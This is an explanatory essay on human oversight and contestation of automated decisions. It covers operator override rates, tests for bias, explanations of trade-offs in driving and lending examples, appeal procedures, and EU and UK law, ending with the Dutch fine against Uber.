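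An algorithm built to predict one outcome can look better than a person simply because the test counts only that outcome, a problem that *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) calls *omitted-payoff bias*. The researchers compared judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm that predicted crime, and one simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But judges may care more about violent crime than other crime, or about racial equality, so the researchers checked those outcomes too. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime while narrowing racial disparities. This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing an objective the test had missed, although a check like this covers only the objectives that somebody thought to measure.

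Bail is also an unusually simple case. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases someone out of sympathy is making a mistake by the law's standard. The researchers point out that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where people may legitimately pursue several objectives. The same difficulty arises in every trade-off in the ride and insurance examples.

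Operators therefore have to record their reasons, because otherwise nobody can separate the 30 justified overrides from the 40 mistakes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends collecting data on both the algorithm's recommendations and how people interpret and act on them. In the child-protection trial, notes from the teams' discussions helped to explain the results by suggesting that the score had drawn workers' attention to facts it didn't include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

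A record of an override is useful only if the operator makes it before she knows the outcome. She should name the objective she was serving and the fact that led her to override the AI, and the organisation should have decided beforehand which objectives can justify an override. Someone who doesn't know how the cases turned out should then check a sample of the records. Otherwise staff may give "hardship" as the reason for any override they can't explain.

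Paperwork can also penalise overriding. If operators have to fill in a form to override the AI but not to agree with it, a tired operator will agree. The organisation can avoid this by requiring reasons for a random sample of the decisions that operators accept.

### Signs of failure and how to find the cause

A low override rate may be a sign of failure. If operators override only five decisions in 1,000, the system may be excellent, the operators may not notice its errors, or they may notice and keep quiet. To find out which, the organisation can add 50 cases that the system is known to get wrong to the queue, making sure that none of the resulting decisions reaches a customer. Operators give their own answer to each case before they see the system's. If they get only ten of the 50 right, they lack information or competence. If they get 35 right but override the system in only ten, they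 can spot the errors but something is stopping them from acting. The organisation can then relax one condition at a time for a random half of the operators, for instance by no longer requiring a supervisor's approval, and see whether they override more of the errors than the other half.

Another sign is that overrides favour one group. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Albright (2023), an earlier version of Albright's paper, reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

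Prejudice is only one possible cause of a gap in override rates between groups. The system may be less accurate for one group, in which case operators who override it more often for that group may be correcting its errors. Differences between offices can also produce a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in which part of the racial gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and part because judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. The first part could occur even if every judge treated all of her own defendants alike.

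To test for prejudice, the organisation can prepare pairs of files that differ only in the person's group and randomly assign each operator one version from every pair. If override rates differ between the two versions, operators are reacting to the group. If they don't, the gap in override rates between groups on real cases must come from something else, such as the cases themselves, the system's errors or how the organisation distributes work. Assigning real cases to operators at random then shows whether particular operators or offices are responsible.

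Override rates can also vary with workload. Suppose underwriters override 12% of decisions on quiet days and 6% on busy ones. They may be rushing on busy days, but those days may also bring simpler cases, such as routine renewals. The insurer can randomly assign incoming cases to a short queue or a long one, so that both contain the same mix and any systematic difference comes from the workload. With 1,000 cases in each queue, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 2.5 percentage points. With 100 in each, it could produce a gap of nearly eight, so a trial that small might not show whether workload matters. The insurer also has to compare errors, because fewer overrides are an improvement if its underwriters usually spoil more decisions than they correct.

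Events outside the case can have a similar effect. After the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. At its lowest, their release rate was down by about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such decline. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so differences between defendants are unlikely to explain the fall.

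None of these tests shows whether an organisation should have an override at all. To find out, it would have to assign cases at random to the system alone, to operators alone and to operators who can override the system, and then measure every objective that the operators may legitimately pursue. If it can't let the system decide alone, it can at least save the system's recommendation before the operator sees the case and assign operators to cases at random, as *Discretion in the Loop* suggests for college advisers. This helps separate the effect of the operator's judgement from that of the tool.

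The most direct test would be to carry out a random half of the overrides and ignore the rest. A taxi company might do this for small changes to a comfort setting, with passengers' consent, but it couldn't for orders to stop.

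## Explaining a trade-off to the person it affects

A person affected by a decision needs to know what the system gave up and why in order to persuade someone with the power to override it. An explanation she can use to contest the decision includes the objectives, the result on each, the best rejected alternative, what that alternative would have sacrificed, the weight or other rule used to make the trade-off, and who set that rule.

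Suppose the car in the ride example values a one-point reduction in sickness risk at half a minute, drives in style B, and has a passenger who wants to know why it didn't choose the gentler style C. The explanation might read:

> The car chose driving style B by weighing journey time against the chance of making you sick. Style B takes 23 minutes and makes about 18 in 100 passengers sick. The closest alternative, style C, takes 27 minutes and makes about 12 in 100 sick. We treat each percentage point of risk as worth half a minute, so C's six-point lower risk is worth three minutes, but C takes four minutes longer. The car would have chosen C if we treated a point as worth more than 40 seconds. Our ride-quality team set the half-minute figure in March, and the head of operations can change it.

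Each part gives the passenger something different to dispute. She might say that she gets sick far more easily than most people. If her own risk is 45% in style B and 30% in style C, B's total is 45.5 and C's is 42, so the car should have chosen C under the company's own rule. She might propose an alternative the designers never considered, such as style B with a short stop halfway. Or she might accept all the figures but argue that half a minute is too little, and she knows whom to write to about that. She can also see from the 40-second figure how close the decision was.

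If the designers used a rule other than weights, the explanation should state that rule. For example, if they limited sickness risk to 25%, there is no weight to report, but the explanation should still give the limit and say that somebody set it.

A common alternative is a list of the inputs that most affected the car's decision, such as traffic, bends and the state of the road. Participants in the EUCA study usually chose this kind of explanation card when their goals conflicted. However, the list doesn't show the passenger what was sacrificed in the trade-off.

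Listing the objectives can still mislead the passenger. B's total of 32 consists of 23 for time and 9 for sickness, so a list could show that time contributed 72% and sickness 28%. She might conclude that the car weights time more than twice as heavily as her comfort. But if every style took 20 minutes longer, the shares would be 83% and 17%, even though the weight and the choice would be the same. The shares depend on both the weight and the length of the trip, and she can't separate the two effects.

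### Producing the explanation automatically

With five driving styles, a person can pick out the best rejected alternative by eye. A robot planning a route through a building may have thousands. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a way for software to find suitable alternatives and describe them. Their robot delivers packages and tries to arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The method applies to *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), which are models in which software chooses an action at each step and chance partly determines what happens next. It works like this:

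1. The designers define each objective in terms that people recognise. The explanation gives travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the explanation counts the places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.
2. The software finds the plan with the lowest weighted sum.
3. For each objective in turn, it sets a target that is better than the chosen plan's result. It then looks for the plan that does best on the other objectives while meeting the target.
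4. If it finds one, it fills in a template that states what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement is "not worth" the deterioration. If no plan does better on an objective, the explanation reports that the chosen plan already has the best possible value.

For example, a robot might explain that it rejected a route that was five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher.

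If the target in step 3 is only slightly better than the current result, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen plan, and the user would learn nothing from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow a more ambitious target, which the alternative can miss as long as it still improves on the chosen plan. Designers decide how ambitious to make the target.

In the ride example, aiming for less sickness than B would lead to C. Aiming for a slightly shorter journey would lead to E (22 minutes, 23% sick), which no weighted sum selects.

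The template doesn't give the weight, although a careful reader could narrow it down. Rejecting C means that a point of risk is worth less than 40 seconds, and rejecting E means that it is worth more than 12. That range is wide, so it would be better to state the weight.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people recruited online and excluded seven for invalid answers. Each participant received a set of preferences in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, and three maps, each with a route proposed by the robot. Participants judged whether each route was the best available by those preferences. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different preferences. All participants saw the route and its results on each objective, and 50 of the remaining 99 also saw the explanations.

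The odds of a correct judgement were about 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion overstates this by describing participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Under the paper's statistical model, a typical participant was right about 68% of the time without explanations and 89% with them when the robot shared the participant's preferences, and about 44% and 75% when it didn't. Confidence also rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, a medium effect (*d* = 0.43).

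The 44% figure is the most worrying because it concerns the people who would have grounds for a complaint. Without an explanation, they were no better than chance at noticing that the robot's priorities differed from their own, yet they were about as confident as everyone else.

The explanations also gave participants figures for the alternatives, which the control group never saw. Those figures may account for most of the benefit, regardless of how the explanations were worded. Participants also had exact preferences and needed only a calculator to apply them. A real passenger may not know how much a minute is worth to her, and if the choice is hard, a minute may have no exact value to her.

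Later work lets users choose the comparison. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024), the user proposes a route for a robot searching for a hidden target, and the explanation compares it with the robot's own. In one example, the user's route happens to do better given where the target really is. The explanation shows that the robot's route finds the target about twice as often over all possible locations, and that finding the target has a much higher weight than the other objective. This is useful when a reasonable decision turns out badly.

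*ParetoChat* (2026) describes a system that lets people ask a language model, in plain language, for a different solution or whether another solution dominates the current one. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, address software that learned its behaviour and has no explicit plan to inspect. They group similar stretches of behaviour, retrain the software without one group, and measure how the result on each objective changes. So far they have applied the method to simulated robots, and it seems more useful to an engineer than to a passenger.

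### Describing a decision and justifying it

The explanation of why the car chose B describes how it made the choice, but doesn't show that half a minute is the right figure. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes explaining a legal decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means giving reasons why it is right and just.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons for an action. Suppose the engineers set the car to give up half a minute to avoid a point of risk because they wanted a car that worked, and the car passed its tests at that value. This explains the weight and identifies the engineers' motive, but gives passengers no reason to accept the weight. If most passengers said in a survey that they would make the same trade, that would be a normative reason for the weight,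 though not a conclusive one.

Huang and Grote apply "justification" to the system as a whole. They cite Dishaw for the opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. For trade-offs, the choice between these views makes little difference when the same weight applies to everyone, because a good reason for the weight supports both the system and the decision.

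Which explanation a person should get depends on what she wants to do with it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that we can't say what counts as an adequate explanation without knowing why it matters and who is owed it. For example, a passenger who wants a gentler ride tomorrow needs to know which setting to change, while one who thinks the company undervalues comfort needs to know why it gave comfort the weight it did.

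She also needs to know that people chose it. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), explanations generated after a decision can lead the public to blame the machine and overlook the people responsible. The delivery robot's template carries this risk because it uses the words "I decided". "Our ride-quality team set the half-minute figure" would be less friendly but more accurate.

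None of this is possible without records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. The company has to save the weight, the options and their estimated results when the car makes the choice, because the team may have changed the weight by the time a complaint arrives.

### What counterfactual explanations miss

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Such statements are easy to understand, and software can generate them with little effort, without anyone examining the model's internals. Huang and Grote use three kinds of error to test whether these explanations help people find grounds to contest a decision.

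Counterfactual explanations can help people challenge discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. He needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, and would hardly have had a case without that information. He also had to show that his illness explained the score and was irrelevant to the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant could receive the same explanation but have no such reports. A statement that an applicant would have got an interview if he were white might be enough by itself to make a case.

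Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Finding this out requires changing both characteristics at once. Three such characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals help less when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would be at lower risk if he weren't vegan. The model has learned that vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument against the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related.

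Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, are least useful for finding wrong data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she would notice the error, because her actual ratio is already below it. But the explanation might concern her savings or her job instead. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

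All three cases are difficult because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Suppose Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The employer could tell him only about the experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this *explanation hacking*, and propose that organisations give the explanation that best conveys why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough. Even if experience was the main reason, Kenji is entitled to object that being white would have changed the outcome.

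Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to submit a limited number of their own queries. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, without waiting for the employer to volunteer either. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. People might use their queries on their strongest suspicions first or spread them over different kinds of input. Since many people won't know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest providing case workers who know the law, the statistics and how earlier challenges went.

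The proposal seems right, but none of the three examples involves a disputed weight. An ordinary counterfactual changes facts about the person but not the weight, so it can't show her that a different weight would have changed the decision. The queries should therefore cover weights as well as personal facts. "C would win if a point were worth more than 40 seconds" is the answer to such a query.

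Contrastive explanations have the same weakness as Kenji's. A taxi company could make B look like the obvious choice by comparing it with D, which is slower and makes more people sick. Sukkerd and colleagues' method makes this harder because it looks for the best alternative on each objective. Letting the passenger name the alternative makes it harder still.

### Do contrastive explanations help?

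In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. They did five tasks alone, 14 with an AI's help, and five more alone to show what they had learned. The AI was right in about 71% of the tasks.

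Some participants saw an ordinary explanation that listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. Others saw a contrast such as "many people would choose resistance training", followed by the reasons pilates was better for someone who also wanted flexibility. A model trained on other people's unaided answers predicted the popular choice. Other groups had no AI, or saw the AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise or with the answer they had just given.

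Among the 628 people in the analysis, those who saw the predicted contrast got 47% of the final tasks right, a modest but useful improvement over the 39% for ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.35). People with no AI got 32%. Those who saw a random contrast got 41%, and the gap between the random and predicted contrasts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Contrasting the AI's choice with the participant's own answer led to a score of 43% and made people feel less competent and less free to choose.

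The contrasts didn't help people decide when to reject the AI. Participants using the AI were 56% accurate with the predicted contrast and 58% accurate with ordinary explanations, which was not a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, participants in both groups followed it 58% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in those tasks the alternative was even worse than the AI's suggestion, so the comparison made a bad choice look good. A weak alternative can therefore mislead people even when nobody intends it to.

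The task also had correct answers, based on an expert's judgement of how much each goal mattered, so the researchers could reasonably treat a different choice as a misconception. But a passenger who prefers C to B may value her comfort more than the designers did, and an explanation that tried to correct her would wrongly treat that difference in values as a mistake.

Other studies have found that people's preferences vary. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 698 people each imagined one of six decisions and ranked six styles of explanation for it. Overall, they ranked a complete list of causes above every kind of contrast for trust, usefulness and understanding. But people who imagined a bank refusing them a loan preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with someone who got a loan. Some participants disliked any comparison with other people,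 and some favoured explanations that mentioned factors they already thought were important. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others.

Liking an explanation is also different from being able to use it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports on 208 people who checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence, though this is only an association.

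An organisation should probably give a short comparison first and make the full list of causes and the underlying data available to anyone who wants them. It should also test whether people can tell from its explanations when the system's priorities differ from their own, as Sukkerd and colleagues did, because a satisfaction survey can't measure this.

### Objections to a right to explanation

Huang and Grote discuss several writers who doubt that people should have a general right to explanations of automated decisions. One complaint is that such a right would set a double standard by requiring more openness from algorithms than anyone expects of companies, public bodies or even good scientific practice. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant often can't say exactly how she weighed experience against qualifications.

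That objection is fair when people demand an explanation of a model's inner workings, but weaker when they ask about a trade-off. If a system uses a weighted sum, the weight already exists as a number in a file and is easy to report, whereas the manager has no such number. The objection is stronger for a system that learned its trade-offs from examples, as language models do, because the developer may not know the weights either.

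Another objection is that ordinary people won't understand the explanation. Grote and Paulo argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on European data protection law, finds that technical explanations can be hard even for lawyers to understand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that even a company's source code, model weights and training data wouldn't give a borrower anything she could act on.

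All this is good evidence against giving people technical material, but weaker evidence against giving them a statement of the trade-off, such as "six points less risk for four more minutes". The participants who judged the delivery robot's routes used this kind of statement well. They weren't specialists, though they had passed a qualifying test and so weren't quite ordinary members of the public. The best argument for case workers is that building a case is harder than reading an explanation, as Yaojun's example shows.

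Companies also object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that a firm may also prefer to give no explanation if one could help someone challenge its algorithm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Wexler, who argues that the privilege protecting trade secrets in court overprotects them, and that encouraging innovation can't justify withholding everything. *The explanation dialogues* accepts that secrecy can limit what a company discloses, provided it doesn't unbearably undermine the right to contest. An explanation of a trade-off fits within that limit fairly easily, because it reveals one weight and the results of two options but not how the company estimated them.

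Finally, people who know how a system works may game it. Huang and Grote add that gaming is easier for people who are already privileged, so explanations could increase inequality. The risk is real when an explanation names an input that people can fake or easily change. It is smaller when an explanation gives the weight between two objectives. A passenger who learns that the car counts a point of risk as equal to half a minute could exaggerate her nausea, but she would only get a slower ride.

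The critics propose alternatives. Taylor would assess how models affect society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions check that models are safe, much as regulators do with medicines. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a right to explanation. Huang and Grote object that these approaches leave out the agency of the people affected, but do not settle how much it is acceptable to sacrifice to preserve that agency. Independent checks are worth having, but a regulator could approve the bank's model without learning that the bank's record of Aisha's debts was out of date.

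## Handling a challenge to a decision

A good explanation is of little use if the objection then goes to somebody who can't change anything. Take Huang and Grote's example of Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A full procedure for her challenge would go like this:

1. The bank tells her that it has refused the mortgage, that software made or influenced the decision, and how and by when she can challenge it.
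2. It gives its reasons, including the trade-off behind the decision, and shows her the record it used.
3. She submits evidence, which can include facts the application form never asked for.
4. A reviewer with the power to approve the mortgage looks at the case again.
5. The reviewer answers each of her arguments in writing, with reasons.
6. If she is right, the bank puts things right for her.
7. The bank looks for other applicants with the same problem and corrects their decisions too.

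The weak point is most likely to be the reviewer. A clerk who can only rerun the software will get another refusal unless a fact has changed. People often defer to a recommendation even when it is wrong, so the reviewer should have to justify agreeing with the software as well as disagreeing with it.

A correct answer can come too late to help. If the house has been sold to someone else by the time the bank approves the mortgage, Aisha may need her fees back or some compensation instead. When a decision takes away something a person already has, such as the account through which she earns her living, the organisation can often postpone the effect until the review is over.

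Organisations easily forget to look for similar cases because nobody asks them to. Aisha's record may be out of date because someone mistyped a date, or because a credit agency's data feed stopped updating in March. If the feed stopped, the bank has probably wrongly refused many other people, most of whom won't complain.

### Four grounds for a challenge

The reviewer has to work out what kind of mistake Aisha is alleging, because that determines what evidence she needs and who can correct it. Aisha may not know what kind it is, so she shouldn't have to choose the right category on a form.

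She may be alleging a *wrong fact*, such as the outdated debts, or a *wrong prediction* based on correct facts. Suppose her income fell last year because she took unpaid leave, and she has since returned to the same job. The model treats the fall as a sign of risk, and she can explain why it isn't one.

She may instead object to an *objective or a weight*. Suppose the bank gains £1,000 when a customer repays a mortgage and loses £4,000 when a customer doesn't. If *p* is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average when 1,000*p* is more than 4,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 80%. Aisha's is 75%, so the bank refuses her. But this calculation ignores what a mortgage is worth to a customer who repays it. If the bank counted that as another £1,000, the threshold would drop to about 67% and the bank would approve her. She can accept every fact and the prediction, and still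 argue that the bank should have counted her interest.

The last ground is that the organisation is using a *rule outside its purpose*. *Two Means to an End Goal*, by Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), describes a model that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The agency serves 13 million households and flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. If an agency stopped a family's payments because of a score like this, the family could object without disputing the score, because a score that is good enough for choosing whom to check may be far too unreliable for deciding who has committed fraud. The best evidence is usually the organisation's own documents about what it built the system to do.

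### What evidence should overturn a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) addresses the first two grounds by examining what evidence should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards. It distinguishes two ways a decision can be correct. The bank's decision is *normatively* correct if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether Aisha would repay. It is *epistemically* correct if it follows from applying the bank's threshold to the true probability that someone with her actual income, debts and other characteristics would repay. If the bank lends to someone with a 95% chance of repaying and she then loses her job and defaults, the decision was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

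They argue that the usual explanations of AI decisions can't establish either kind of error. Suppose Aisha learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved her with £50 more income. If she and an otherwise identical applicant with that income ought to get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the other applicant's approval. Or suppose LIME, which estimates how each input pushes the result up or down in cases close to hers, indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That is odd, and suggests that the model is wrong about somebody like her, though not necessarily about her. Her sense of what is odd may also be mistaken. A bank can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently even if they are otherwise identical, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the loan.

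Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with Huang and Grote less than their paper's title suggests. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which an odd explanation can provide. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make a challenge succeed once it is under review, and they propose three kinds.

Wrong data is the most convincing ground for challenging a decision. If Aisha proves what her debts are, and the bank's model approves her with the correct figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. To find out whether an error changed the result, she needs to see her record and test a limited number of alternative inputs.

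*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models give different results for the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and all of them predict about equally well. Of these, 70 refuse Aisha and 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

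That bound is of limited help to Aisha, because it concerns a model picked at random and doesn't show that her own refusal is wrong. Most of the equally good models give the same result, so the bank could reasonably stand by its decision. But if the split were 52 to 48, the outcome would have depended almost entirely on the random starting point, and a person ought to decide her mortgage instead. So multiplicity seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it.

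The third kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts the model did not use. For example, a student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are as good as the evidence allows.

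When one kind of mistake is worse than another, the theorem means that more evidence improves the weighted total of harm, not necessarily the number of mistakes. Suppose 300 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, and the bank's threshold for approval is 80%. The bank approves them all and 45 default. Extra evidence then divides them into 200 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 65% chance. The bank refuses the second group, of whom 65 would have repaid, and 10 people in the first group default. It now makes 75 mistakes instead of 45. But if a default is four times as bad as a lost customer, the total harm falls from 180 units to 105. This total depends on whose losses the weights include.

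Appeals carry a different risk because the people who bring them choose which evidence to submit. For example, an applicant might send a letter from her employer but leave out a warning about redundancies. A reviewer should ask what evidence she could be expected to have, and what it means if she hasn't sent it.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that all this could be expensive and expose company secrets. They answer that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it can't support people in contesting it.

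### Why complaints about weights need more than one person

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the organisation's own norms, such as the bank's threshold, on the grounds that fairness researchers already discuss them widely. But many people want to challenge those norms. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 58 people about a fictional case in which a bank refused a home loan. When asked what they would contest, 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision and their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI.

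It is hard for one person to win such a challenge. Suppose that 1,200 of the bank's last 10,000 applicants had between a 67% and an 80% chance of repaying. If the reviewer applies the lower threshold only to Aisha, she treats the other 1,199 worse just because they didn't complain. If she applies it to everyone, the bank makes 1,200 more loans, and perhaps a quarter of those borrowers default. The bank may then raise its interest rates, which would affect its other customers. A reviewer who handles individual files should not decide this alone.

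Aisha also lacks evidence beyond her own case. She can prove what she owes, but she can't see how many people fall just below the threshold, what happened to similar borrowers, or whether the refusals are concentrated in one group. A consumer association or a trade union can collect cases and pay for an analysis. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that individual grievances may not address systemic harm unless there is some way to combine them.

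Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who also distinguished individual from collective contestation, and court challenges from those made through other channels. The experts sorted 40 cards with explanation and contestation mechanisms into their own categories, then advised both a fictional welfare recipient flagged for fraud and the agency that had flagged her. They stressed that explanations and appeals are ineffective if the policy behind the system is flawed. These are the opinions of a small group, but the point is hard to dispute, because a reviewer who correctly applies a bad threshold will reject every appeal against it.

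An organisation can make collective challenges possible without waiting for a lawsuit. Its reviewers can record every complaint about a weight, explain to the complainant that reviewers can't change it, and pass the complaint to the person who can. That person should have a deadline for comparing results under the current and proposed weights, and should publish the decision with reasons. If the weight changes, the organisation should reopen the past refusals that the new weight would have reversed.

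One person's case is sometimes enough to show that a decision was wrong, as when a reviewer has overlooked a hardship exception that a bank's rules already allow. A court can also use a single case to set a rule for everyone.

### How far the law reaches

The main EU and UK laws on automated decisions do not give people a general right to have a weight changed. These laws mostly concern the individual result, although some may let a person find out what the weight was. Other laws can make a particular weight illegal, for example by prohibiting discrimination.

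Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The person can use these rights to complain about the weight given to an objective, but the organisation only has to reconsider their case.

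In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the credit agency. Otherwise, agencies and lenders might have avoided Article 22, because the agency could say that it had only calculated a score and the lender could say that its staff had made the decision. The Court didn't rule on how heavily an agency may weigh any factor.

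*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) comes closest to addressing the weights. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. An explanation of the principles might well have to include how heavily the main factors counted, but learning a weight doesn't let the customer change it. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result, though this, like other counterfactual explanations, would leave out the weights.

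Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the evidence they recommend, including alternative inputs and the disagreement between models. They rely partly on Recital 71, which calls on organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. This is a reasonable interpretation, but recitals explain a law's aims and aren't binding by themselves. Even if a court accepted the argument, the evidence would help people challenge wrong facts and predictions, but not the weights given to competing objectives.

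In November 2025, the European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of a package called the digital omnibus, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The proposed text would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make automated decisions easier to defend but would not change who sets the weights. Anyone relying on Article 22 should check whether the EU has adopted the proposal, which is separate from the omnibus law on AI that took effect in July 2026.

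Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. This protects affected people indirectly, through corrections to individual decisions, but gives them no right they can invoke themselves. Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The weight given to an objective could count as a main element, but the article entitles people only to an explanation.

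Neither article is much use yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the new law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 14 is one of those duties. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, so people probably can't rely on it until the rules for that list apply.

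The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. It lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in more situations, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so having an employee approve whatever the software recommends shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules. Like those in Article 22, these safeguards apply to the individual result.

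### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions it made about its drivers from 2018 to 2022. CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, which cut drivers off from the rides they relied on for income. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the authority also found Uber hadn't properly told drivers when automated systems were making the decisions.

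The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

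Uber disputes part of the finding and plans to appeal. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which can also cost drivers income.

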